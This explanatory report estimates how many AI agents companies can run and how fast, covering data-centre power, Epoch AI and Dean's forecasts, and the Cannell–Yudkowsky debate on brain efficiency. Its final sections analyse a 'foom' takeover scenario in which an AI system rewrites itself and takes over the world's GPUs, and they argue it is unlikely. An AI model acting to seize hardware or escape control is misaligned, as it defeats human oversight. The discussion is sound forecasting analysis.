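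Existing power plants might also be able to supply more data centres than it seems, since the grid needs its full capacity for only a few hours a year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. But Ostrovsky says companies would already be doing this if it were easy.

Ardestani and colleagues agree that chips and buildings cost far more than electricity, so the two sides disagree mainly about how quickly companies can get power by paying for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, modelled data-centre finances and found that how soon a site gets power matters more than the price of that power. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt site more than $500 million over its life. For a 1-gigawatt site, the cost would be about $5 billion, roughly the price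 of a private power plant.

Power therefore probably limits how many copies of a model a company can run this year or next, because the company can't get a new power plant or grid connection in time at any price. Power is less likely to be the limit over five years if companies keep paying a premium and manufacturers keep expanding.

Local opposition could weaken that forecast, because money may not overcome it. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states chose new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by the group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Voters complained about electricity bills, pollution and water use.

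So far, such measures have stopped little construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, while companies expected to bring 38 GW into service by 2027. State laws often protect projects already approved. Many of the new measures are also narrower than a ban, and some last only 180 days.

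The most common type of restriction in the Midwest limits a data centre's power, usually to 25 megawatts. That would rule out a 1 GW campus, but companies could still run models at smaller sites, because copies that work separately don't need to be in the same place. If each token takes 0.4 joules, a 25-megawatt site could run about half a million copies, based on Epoch AI's breakdown. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their larger ones face delays.

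## How many AI workers a company can run, and how fast

A company's chips and power determine how many tokens its AI models can produce each second. The more tokens a task takes, the fewer tasks the company can complete with that output. How soon copies of a model finish a task depends on their speed and on whether they can work on different parts of it at the same time.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could do at the time, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. A digital worker means the amount of work one person does in an eight-hour day, not one copy of a model.

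### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first starts from the number of chips. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run finished models. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5–30% and calculated roughly 10²⁵ operations a day, about an eighth of the maximum for 480,000 H100s running constantly with 8-bit numbers.

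OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5, its main model at the time. Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations. That gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The second method starts from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter more for companies that build their own products on the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

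This is about 220 million tokens a second, or 460 per H100-equivalent. Erdil's calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gave about 530 per H100 at the best-value setting, so the estimate is plausible for a model of that kind.

The energy per token also looks reasonable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of server and network power. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The 480,000 H100-equivalents would therefore draw 400 to 700 megawatts at full power, which works out to roughly 2 to 3 joules per token before cooling.

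### From tokens to working days

The number of workers depends heavily on what counts as a day's work:

| Basis of the conversion | Tokens per working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Measured tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Measured tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Computation of a human brain | Not used | About 100,000 |

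People think much more than they write or say, so Epoch AI used an estimate of the speed of thought, about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. The figure of 80 million workers assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The second conversion uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that times skilled people on software tasks and checks whether AI models can do them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, 3 to 33 times as many as a person would think in that time. On other tasks, such as translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would, so Epoch AI combined the two conversions.

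Some earlier estimates divided a company's computing capacity by that of a human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 workers. But GPT-5 could produce 1,700 to 10,000 tokens a second with 10¹⁵ operations a second, and this method counts all of that output as one person's work. Epoch AI says this estimate is about 500 times smaller than its own, but the factor calculated from its figures is about 60.

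The median of 7 million workers implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per working day. Companies' actual use per employee is similar. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which it converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. These figures only weakly support the estimate, because helping an employee may take far fewer tokens than replacing one.

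The same conversion also shows how fast a copy works compared with a person. At 50 tokens a second, a copy writes six times as fast as a person thinks. But if it needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do work that takes a person an hour, it will take between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours. To match the person on a task that needs 1 million tokens, it would have to produce about 280 tokens a second. Comparing AI's speed with that of human thought can therefore greatly overstate how quickly it finishes its work.

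Copies can also run around the clock instead of eight hours a day. At 50 tokens a second, a copy produces 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours, or 1.6 working days' worth, so about 4.4 million copies would do the work of the 7 million digital workers.

The number of copies a company can run also depends heavily on how much text each one handles. Epoch AI calculated that all the GB200s and GB300s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, given 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce only 500 million. If digital workers have to read long documents or large programs, a company may therefore be able to run far fewer of them than it would estimate from chat messages.

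### What 7 million workers would mean

Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger. Epoch AI concludes that this many workers couldn't drive explosive economic growth, even if each could do everything a person can. The effect on AI research could be larger, because the leading AI companies have only about 10,000 employees between them. If digital workers could do those employees' jobs, even the low estimate of 400,000 digital workers would be 40 times as many.

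They would also be cheap. At $10 per million output tokens, GPT-5 does an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The main objection is that GPT-5 could do only some of an engineer's tasks, and more computing power would not have let it do the rest. The figure of 7 million is therefore an estimate of capacity on certain tasks, not of how many people AI could replace.

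OpenAI's capacity has grown since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of OpenAI's capacity over the year went to running models for users. Half of the year-end total could run nearly 13 million digital workers if model size and tokens per task stayed the same.

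### Copies against speed in AI 2027

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out how fast each copy runs. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) calculates both the number of copies and their speed for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. The example uses 1,000 chips of a kind that doesn't exist yet. Each has 17.8 terabytes of memory, 720 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 60 times the area of an H100's processor.

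The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Each copy works with 20,000 tokens of text, and its KV cache takes up 25 gigabytes. Dean works out two extreme ways to use the chips:

| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per model instance | 1 | 10 |
| Copies per instance | 440 | 10 |
| Total copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Data read at each step (TB) | 16 | 5.3 |
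| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second for all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

With one instance per chip, Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes of memory for other uses, which leaves 11 terabytes for caches, enough for 440 copies. At each step the chip reads 5 terabytes of weights and 11 of caches, which takes 22 milliseconds. Spreading an instance over ten chips gives it ten times the bandwidth and only a third as much to read, so each step takes less than a millisecond.

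Making each copy 30 times as fast therefore leaves 440 times fewer copies, and total output falls by a factor of about 15 because fewer copies share the weights. With 440 copies, the chips read 25 gigabytes of cache and 11 gigabytes of weights for each token, but with ten copies, each token's share of the weights rises to 500 gigabytes.

If the chips drew the same power in both cases, each token from a fast copy would take about 15 times as much energy. Dean expects data centres in 2027 to need 550 watts per H100-equivalent, and each of these chips is equivalent to 100 H100s. The fleet would then draw 55 megawatts and use about 3 joules per token when running many copies, or 41 when running fast ones.

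Dean expects an AI company to balance the number of copies against their speed, but calls the even balance in the forecast a naive guess. The forecast has 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second on 10,000 chips by the end of the year. The forecast's summary gives higher year-end figures of about 1 million copies at 500 words a second.

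### Checking the calculation

Dean assumes, in a note, that groups of attention heads share their keys and values, which cuts the cache to a tenth of the size it would otherwise be. Without this sharing, a model with the stated 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide, would need 250 gigabytes of cache for 20,000 tokens of text, and only 44 copies would fit on each chip. The assumption is reasonable, since Llama and DeepSeek models already use methods of this kind. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 1.25 megabytes in the forecast, although DeepSeek-V3 is a much smaller model.

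Another note describes the chip's memory as 360 stacks of 24 gigabytes each, which total 8.6 terabytes, about half of the stated 17.8. If the smaller figure were right, each chip would have room for only about 73 copies.

The 440,000 copies also need nearly all of the chips' arithmetic capacity. If the model uses all 10 trillion parameters for every token, running 440 copies at 45 tokens a second takes about 99% of a chip's peak 4-bit speed. In Epoch AI's comparison with benchmarks of Kimi K2.5, GPUs reached about 65% of their peak. At that share of peak speed, each copy would produce about 30 tokens a second.

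A mixture of experts would need less arithmetic but more memory. Dean treats a 20-trillion-parameter model that uses 2.5 trillion parameters per token as roughly equivalent to the 10-trillion-parameter model. Its weights would take 10 terabytes instead of 5, so only about 240 copies would fit on each chip.

For the fast copies, Dean makes an even more optimistic assumption, that communication between the ten chips takes no time. At 1,350 tokens a second, each token takes 0.74 milliseconds. If a 250-layer model needs four exchanges per layer, as in Erdil's count, and each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds, the exchanges alone take 1.5 milliseconds per token, about twice as long.

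Epoch AI's comparison gives a rough idea of the combined effect. In those benchmarks, GPUs achieved 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and each step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. Applied to Dean's chips, these figures reduce both speeds:

| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's calculation (tokens per second) | 45 | 1,350 |
| With measured bandwidth and delay | 13 | 134 |

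Each fast copy is then only about 10 times as fast as a slow one, and total output falls by a factor of about 40 instead of 15. The actual drop could be smaller, because speculative decoding can triple decoding speed and specialised software has already avoided much of the 5-millisecond delay on current GPUs. But the correction affects fast copies much more than slow ones, so the forecast probably underestimates how much total output is lost by running copies faster.

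### The forecast and the hardware of late 2026

Dean's estimates of how much computing capacity companies would have were much better. Epoch AI's later figures come close to most of them:

| | Dean's forecast | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents worldwide, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold |
| Leading company's average in 2025 | 1 million | About 0.9 million for OpenAI |
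| Leading company's average in 2026 | 4 million | Just under 4 million, if OpenAI's capacity quadruples |
| Watts per H100-equivalent in 2025 | 750 | About 1,090 for OpenAI |

The averages for OpenAI assume steady growth from one year-end to the next. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI is the leading company. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic at 1.19 million. The interval for DeepMind includes OpenAI's whole range.

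Dean expected the leading company to use 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, so Dean's forecast is still plausible.

OpenAI's hardware used more power per unit of computing than Dean expected for 2025, and the gap is probably larger than the table shows, because Dean's figure includes cooling and OpenAI's probably doesn't. Newer sites should be more efficient. Epoch AI's estimates for the planned Stargate site in Milam imply about 340 watts per H100-equivalent, well below the 550 watts Dean expected for 2027.

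The fleet of 1,000 chips is not large by current standards. It has the arithmetic capacity of 100,000 H100s, about 6% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Dean also expects a company to use about 6% of its capacity to run AI researchers.

Nvidia's racks already come close to the hypothetical chip in memory and bandwidth, too. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory, slightly more than Dean's chip, and 576 terabytes a second of bandwidth, 20% less than the chip. Nvidia had sold about 21,000 of these racks by the end of 2025. But each draws about 140 kilowatts, compared with the 55 that Dean's figures imply for the chip. A Vera Rubin rack has more than twice the chip's bandwidth, and Nvidia's customers have normally reserved 136 kilowatts for it, so its bandwidth per watt is close to the forecast.

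The 72 GPUs in a rack still have to exchange results at every layer, so the rack isn't equivalent to one chip. These exchanges mainly limit copies of the model that run at high speed.

OpenAI already sells access to models at the speeds Dean expected for early 2027. GPT-6 Astra runs at 300 tokens a second and GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750. But OpenAI hasn't said how large these models are or how many copies it can run this fast, so these speeds don't confirm the forecast of 300,000 copies.

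Direct measurements could replace some of these assumptions. Artificial Analysis now runs a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at a set speed.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a group of about 10,000 AI agents to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down, according to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. Mathematicians had worked on the question for roughly 90 years.

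The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The real total is lower, because OpenAI moved many of the agents from other problems partway through.

The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million each. That averages 41 tokens a second per agent over 88 hours, close to the 45 in Dean's set-up with many copies. When they were writing, the agents probably exceeded this average, since some joined late and all must have spent time waiting for programs to run.

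At the ratio of tokens to human work on METR's software tasks, 130 billion tokens would correspond to 65 to 650 years of human work, at 250 working days a year. But software tasks are a poor guide to research mathematics, and many of the tokens went into approaches that failed.

This was a small part of OpenAI's capacity. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the company produced 130 billion tokens about every ten minutes, though with a different model. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the computing cost several million dollars. If that covers all the problems the agents attempted, which took about 300 billion output tokens, the cost was probably $10 to $30 per million output tokens.

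The agents also needed little power. They produced about 410,000 tokens a second on average, which takes less than 1 megawatt at 2 joules per token. Rereading long texts adds to the energy agents use, and Hausfather's estimate for his coding agent works out at about 48 joules per output token. At that rate, the 10,000 agents would have drawn about 20 megawatts, or 2% of the power of a 1-gigawatt site.

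### Which steps ran in parallel

OpenAI split the agents into groups and asked some to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they can break down. These attempts didn't depend on each other, so they could run at the same time. Even within the group that succeeded, the agents seem to have worked mostly alone. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote.

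Other steps had to wait for earlier ones to finish. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI waited until they had solved it before moving more agents to Navier–Stokes and giving them the Euler result. OpenAI also stopped to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. After the agents had found the proof, another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

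The agents also built on years of human work. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a method that Luis Martínez-Zoroa introduced in a 2021 doctoral thesis and developed with Diego Córdoba. How much the agents owed to others is disputed. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on the same equations, has questioned how OpenAI got its result so fast. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster's work before its release. Either way, the 88 hours don't include the earlier human work, so they don't measure how long the agents would have taken from scratch.

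### When numbers can replace speed

Ten thousand slow copies can summarise 10,000 contracts as quickly as one copy that runs 10,000 times as fast. But if each step of an argument depends on the one before, 10,000 copies finish it no sooner than one of them would. Most large projects contain both kinds of work. If the parallel part divides perfectly and the chain of dependent steps runs separately, the total time is:

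time = tokens in the longest chain ÷ serial speed + all other tokens ÷ throughput

This is a version of Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing. The next table applies it to a project of 130 billion tokens on Dean's 1,000 chips, using Dean's own speeds:

| Tokens in the longest chain | 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second (hours) | 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second (hours) |
|---|---|---|
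| 100,000 | 2.4 | 27 |
| 1 million | 8 | 27 |
| 4.2 million | 28 | 28 |
| 13 million | 82 | 29 |
| 100 million | 619 | 47 |

The two set-ups take equally long when the chain has 4.2 million tokens, which is only one token in every 31,000. With a longer chain, the fast copies finish first even though they produce a fifteenth as many tokens. At the lower speeds that the benchmarks suggest, the break-even point rises only to about one token in 10,000, so the larger number of slower copies finishes first in somewhat more cases.

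Nobody knows how long the chain was in the Navier–Stokes project. It can't have been much longer than what an agent could write in 88 hours, which is about 13 million tokens at the average speed. If it was that long, Dean's fast copies would have finished in about 29 hours and the slow ones in about 82. If it was 1 million tokens, the slow copies would have finished in 8 hours.

A company can also mix the two. Suppose it uses 900 of the chips for 396,000 slow copies and the other 100 for 100 fast ones. With a chain of 13 million tokens, the fast copies would finish the chain in less than 3 hours, and the slow ones would finish everything else in about 2 hours. The project would take less than 5 hours, far less than with either set-up alone.

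In research, nobody knows in advance which steps belong to the chain. A company may have to try thousands of approaches to find one that works, and running many copies helps with that. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63% with 100 attempts and more than 99% with 500, so copies beyond that would add almost nothing. If the attempts all fail for the same reason, such as a gap in the model's knowledge, more copies don't help. The OpenAI researchers seem to have tried to avoid this by encouraging the groups to explore different approaches.

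Dean expects AI companies to shift towards speed in 2028 because each additional copy will be worth less. This is a guess, and whether it holds depends on the kind of work. Companies that sell AI to millions of customers will still need many copies.

Some delays affect both fast and slow copies. An AI researcher has to wait for experiments to run, and a coding agent has to wait for its tests. This is partly why the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol sped up whole tasks much less than it sped up writing. In Dean's forecast, the share of computing capacity that goes to experiments rises from 5% in 2025 to 35% by the end of 2027. The share for running AI researchers rises only from 3% to 6%, because running more would leave too little capacity for their experiments.

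### More copies and more speed from better algorithms

Better algorithms can increase both the number of copies and their speed on the same hardware. Dean expects the best model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming much more capable, mainly because AI researchers will find more efficient designs. That is one of the forecast's most speculative assumptions, but its effect on the 1,000 chips is easy to calculate:

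| Model | 440,000 copies: tokens per second each | 1,000 copies: tokens per second each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion parameters | 45 | 1,350 |
| 2 trillion parameters, same cache | 60 | 5,760 |
| 2 trillion parameters, cache one-fifth the size | 225 | 6,860 |

These limits account only for memory bandwidth, and communication delays would lower the fast speeds considerably. Smaller weights help the fast copies most, because weights make up nearly all of what their chips read. For the slow copies, chips read mostly caches, so smaller weights raise their speed by only a third. Shrinking the caches as well makes the slow copies five times as fast. The company could instead keep them at 45 tokens a second and run five times as many.

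A model that needs fewer tokens for the same task has a similar effect. If it needs half as many, each copy finishes in half the time and the same chips can do twice as much work, even though the number of copies and their speed in tokens per second stay the same.

The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, the amount of arithmetic the chips can do, grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Publications*. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work. Some of that gain probably came from hardware, because memory bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic speed, but Epoch's summary doesn't specify how much came from software.

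## The human brain as a yardstick, and the physical limits of chips

The human brain runs on roughly 10 to 20 watts, and a copy of a language model can run on about as little. Qwen 3 235B can use 0.4 joules per token on a busy server, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second accounts for 20 watts of GPU power. That copy writes about six times as fast as a person thinks, though it can't do everything a person can. Its power use is this low only because it shares the model's weights with many other copies.

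People who forecast AI progress disagree about what the brain's low power use implies. In 2022, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who runs a market for renting GPUs, argued that the brain is close to the best achievable trade-off between energy, size and speed. If so, AI hardware can't suddenly leap far ahead of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physical limits allow.

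### Landauer's limit

Both of them compare the brain with a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Refrigerating a chip doesn't get around the limit, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

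Ordinary chips erase bits whenever they compute. Multiplying 3 by 8 gives 24, and so does multiplying 4 by 6, so you can't recover the inputs from the answer alone. When the chip overwrites the inputs, that information is lost. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so it could use less energy than Landauer's limit allows. Engineers haven't yet shown that such a computer would be practical.

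Reliable computing takes more energy than Landauer's minimum. Heat can flip a stored bit, with a probability of about e^(−E ÷ kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. If the barrier equals Landauer's minimum, the probability is one half and the bit is useless. A barrier of one electronvolt, about 56 times the minimum, reduces the probability to about 2 in 10¹⁷.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, uses Landauer's limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Landauer's limit allows 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, so a chip could do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, so the limit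 is about 3 million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

### Cannell's estimate for the brain

Cannell calculated the least power that ordinary, irreversible hardware would need to do what the brain does. The calculation has two main parts:

| Part of the brain | Calculation | Minimum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring between neurons | 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre | 1 |
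| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each | 0.1 to 1 |

Cannell treats each synapse, the connection between two neurons, as a small analog multiplier. An analog device represents a number by an amount of charge, and random noise limits its precision. Each additional bit of precision requires four times as many charge carriers, so 8 bits require about 100,000 carriers. At 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, one operation uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

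The two parts add up to a minimum of between 1 and 2 watts. Cannell uses 10 watts for the brain's actual power, which would be within a factor of ten of that minimum.

The synapse figure depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse at about 5 bits, which would take 64 times less energy than 8 bits, but argues that a few highly precise synapses use most of the energy. Even if the synapses used almost no power, the wiring would still use a watt.

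Cannell also attributes the brain's slowness to heat. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while computer chips run at around a billion cycles a second. Power use rises in proportion to speed, so a brain-like circuit that uses 10 watts at 1,000 cycles a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. In a volume of about one litre, it would overheat long before reaching a billion cycles a second.

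The brain trades speed for a very large memory that it can use all at once. A synapse both stores a connection's strength, or weight, and does the arithmetic with it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch weights from separate memory as a GPU does. Cannell calculates that moving a brain's worth of weights 3 centimetres would take about 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts if done 100 times a second. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has about one neuron for every 10,000 connections.

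### More minds, but not faster ones

GPUs have plenty of arithmetic capacity, but much less memory and memory bandwidth than the brain. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a 2023 follow-up, gives these rough figures:

| | Human brain | High-end GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10 terabytes | 100 gigabytes |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁴, equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁶ on a GPU | 10¹⁵ |
| Memory accesses per second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² |

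In the original 2022 argument, Cannell estimated the brain's memory at about 100 terabytes, so holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could do enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies of the network. The copies could share the weights, but none could run much faster than a brain, because the GPUs would have to read the weights again at every step. The system would draw about 1 megawatt. That is 1 kilowatt per copy, roughly 100 times the power a brain uses.

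With a million GPUs, a company could run a million copies, for example 1,000 copies each of 1,000 different networks. Cannell argues that it couldn't instead run 1,000 copies at 1,000 times the speed.

Spreading the same network over more GPUs would leave each with fewer weights to read, but Erdil's calculation shows why this would have added little speed on the hardware of the time. Suppose a 100-terabyte network has 250 layers, as in Dean's forecast, and needs four exchanges between GPUs per layer. It would fit on 1,250 H100s and run at about 16 steps a second. With the delays that Erdil took from Nvidia's software, 10,000 H100s would raise this only to about 17, because the GPUs would spend nearly all their time on exchanges.

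People think at the equivalent of about 8 tokens a second, so both systems would run at about twice human speed. Cannell's claim therefore holds up well for a network of that size on H100s.

With a better network, 10,000 H100s could reach about 220 steps a second if each exchange took 1.5 microseconds, as Davies and colleagues assume for special low-latency hardware. But they studied at most 128 chips, and keeping the delay that low across 10,000 would be much harder. Mixtures of experts could also help when few copies are running.

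### Why Cannell doubts a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky has described a scenario, often called "foom", in which an AI system slightly more capable than people repeatedly rewrites itself and becomes vastly more capable within days or hours. Cannell calls this possible but unlikely. A large jump has to come from more hardware, more efficient hardware or better software, and Cannell sees obstacles to each.

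New chips take months or years to develop and manufacture, so an AI system that wanted more computing power within days would have to take over existing GPUs. In 2023, Cannell estimated that there were fewer than a million high-end GPUs. If each did 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could do about 10²⁶ operations a day.

Cannell compares this with the computing needed to train a human-level system. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in 32 years. Allowing for GPUs' inefficiency and lower memory bandwidth, Cannell estimates that training such a system would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and ten times as many for each level above that.

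At the high end, the next level would take 10²⁷ operations, or about ten days on all the world's high-end GPUs combined. At the low end, Cannell expects perhaps three levels in a week, but by the same arithmetic the first two would take about a day and the third another ten days.

Cannell thinks such a fast takeoff would require four unlikely things to be true at once. The system would need to control a large share of the world's GPUs, have a much better design than competing teams' systems, and be able to train efficiently on GPUs scattered around the world. Training a human-level system would also have to take no more than about 10²⁴ operations. Renting every flagship GPU would have cost over $1 million an hour, and Cannell estimated that only about 10% were available to rent.

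Better software could avoid these limits, and Cannell recognises that software is the main uncertainty. But he argues that a vastly better design is unlikely, because evolution found similar neural circuits several times and AI researchers have arrived at similar designs. Forethought is much more optimistic, estimating that better software could be equivalent to about 12 orders of magnitude more computing. This is an upper limit, based largely on how much better human learning could be, and doesn't show how quickly anyone could approach it.

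### Yudkowsky's claim and the replies to Cannell

In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the brain wastes energy by pumping thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre after every signal. General intelligence also evolved recently, so its "software" is unlikely to be anywhere near optimal.

Cannell sees two ways to read the half-million figure. The first is that engineers could build a brain-like machine that uses half a million times less energy than the brain without being much larger or slower. Cannell calculates that a millionfold saving would leave about one electronvolt per synaptic operation, thousands of times less than a reliable 8-bit analog operation needs. The second is that Yudkowsky is comparing the brain with an ideal reversible computer. Cannell accepts that this gap exists but doubts that an AI system could exploit it soon.

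Forethought's figures suggest that Yudkowsky's number is a reasonable estimate of the brain's distance from Landauer's limit. The brain does 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per joule, and the limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ is 300,000 to 3 million times higher. Cannell's minimum energy is much higher than Landauer's because it includes wires, reliability and the precision of analog signals. Yudkowsky and Cannell could both be roughly right, since they refer to different limits.

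A writer using the name DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell in 2023 that the brain is not close to the thermodynamic limits on computation. Other critics disputed Cannell's figure for wires, which assumes that a signal must use a certain amount of energy for every nanometre it travels. One pointed out that a 10-gigabit Ethernet cable carries data 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, 20 to 50 times less than Cannell's figure for a 1-volt wire.

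A thick cable can do this because a pulse travels along it without the sender having to charge the whole cable. With the tiny wires on a chip, the sender does have to charge the whole wire. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives their capacitance as about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has hardly changed in more than a decade. Charging one nanometre of such a wire to 1 volt takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is Cannell's figure. But the energy depends on the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts it would be 100 times lower. Cannell's figure therefore describes present wires well, but isn't a physical minimum.

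Critics also objected that Cannell had estimated the temperature of a smaller brain from how much heat it would radiate, when brains and chips lose most of their heat to blood, air or water. They argued that a smaller machine could use stronger cooling. Cannell answered that the brain already has liquid cooling, and that a smaller machine has less surface through which to remove the heat.

#### Whether energy matters

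Even if GPUs are inefficient, a company can supply them with more power. At 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a copy that draws 1 kilowatt all year costs $1,300 to $1,750, far less than a worker's salary. Hardware also costs more than power. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023.

Cannell agrees that using 100 or even 1,000 times as much energy as a brain wouldn't stop companies from building human-level AI, though a billion times would. Cannell thinks energy efficiency matters mainly because it improves together with other things. Smaller transistors have made computing cheaper as well as more efficient, and when transistors stop shrinking, progress on both should slow.

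One critic offered Cannell an even $1,000 bet that computing per dollar would keep doubling at least every three years for six years. Cannell was open to it but wanted to define the terms first. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) supports the critic so far. It found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years and prices every five years, so speed per dollar has doubled about every two years, but much of that growth came before the bet was offered.

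Other critics thought that efficiency per joule was the wrong measure of danger. Birds fly very efficiently, but a jet that burns far more fuel is much faster. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where much of the debate took place, argued that an AI system could outcompete humanity by building a brain the size of a factory, however inefficient that brain was.

Cannell replied that AI can surpass people, but that building a factory takes time. Cannell was arguing against the idea that an AI system could improve itself by several orders of magnitude within days on its existing hardware. The argument answers that scenario better than it answers the wider concern, because, as one critic pointed out, AI systems that designed much better hardware over a longer period could still be dangerous.

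#### What a faster machine can do differently

Yudkowsky also argued that a machine able to run a billion steps in sequence could solve some problems with far fewer operations than a brain would need. The brain can do only about 100 sequential steps per second, so it has to do much more in parallel.

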